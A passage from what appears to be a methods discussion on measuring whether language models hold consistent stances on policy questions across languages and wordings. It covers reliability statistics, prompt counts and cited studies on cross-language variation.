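Two instruments can disagree even when the model has a stance. They may cover different policies, one may make the answer "no" more likely, or a weak opinion may come out as neutral on one and mildly positive on the other. A researcher can deal with these possibilities by using the same policy in both, balancing the direction and order of the questions, and recording weak answers separately from opposite ones.

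If the instruments still disagree, it matters whether the disagreement is predictable. Suppose the model supports the car ban in Italian and opposes it in German, and continues to do so with new wordings. The model then has a stance in each language, and an average of 50% would describe neither. Amayuelas and colleagues found predictable patterns of this kind, with the average of ten models predicting how the eleventh would vary across languages and topics (a correlation of 0.61). However, all the models received the same translations, so the pattern may come partly from their wording.

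The argument that a model has no stance is strongest when equivalent wordings produce opposite answers and the results for some wordings don't predict the results for others. A better aggregator can't fix this, because its verdict would still mostly reflect the choice of wordings. But using too few prompts can produce the same results. In *Clash of Languages*, the correlation between two halves of the data was 0.93 for the pattern across languages and topics but only 0.40 for individual combinations of model, language and topic. By the standard formula for test length, four times as many prompts would raise 0.40 to about 0.73. If the correlation stayed low as prompts were added, the researcher could reasonably conclude that the model has no general stance on that policy.

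Whether a model's stance carries over can depend on the issue. None of the nine models Alali and colleagues tested changed its majority stance on the blockade of Qatar under any prompting method. On Kashmir, eight of the nine departed from their majority stance when answering at least one paraphrase. Röttger and colleagues saw a similar mixture and recommend making claims about particular settings rather than about a model's values in general.

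Sometimes the disagreement has a reason that argumentation can help find. If the model supports the car ban whenever the prompt mentions the exemption for disabled residents and opposes it otherwise, the wordings describe two different policies. The researcher can then report a separate stance on each.
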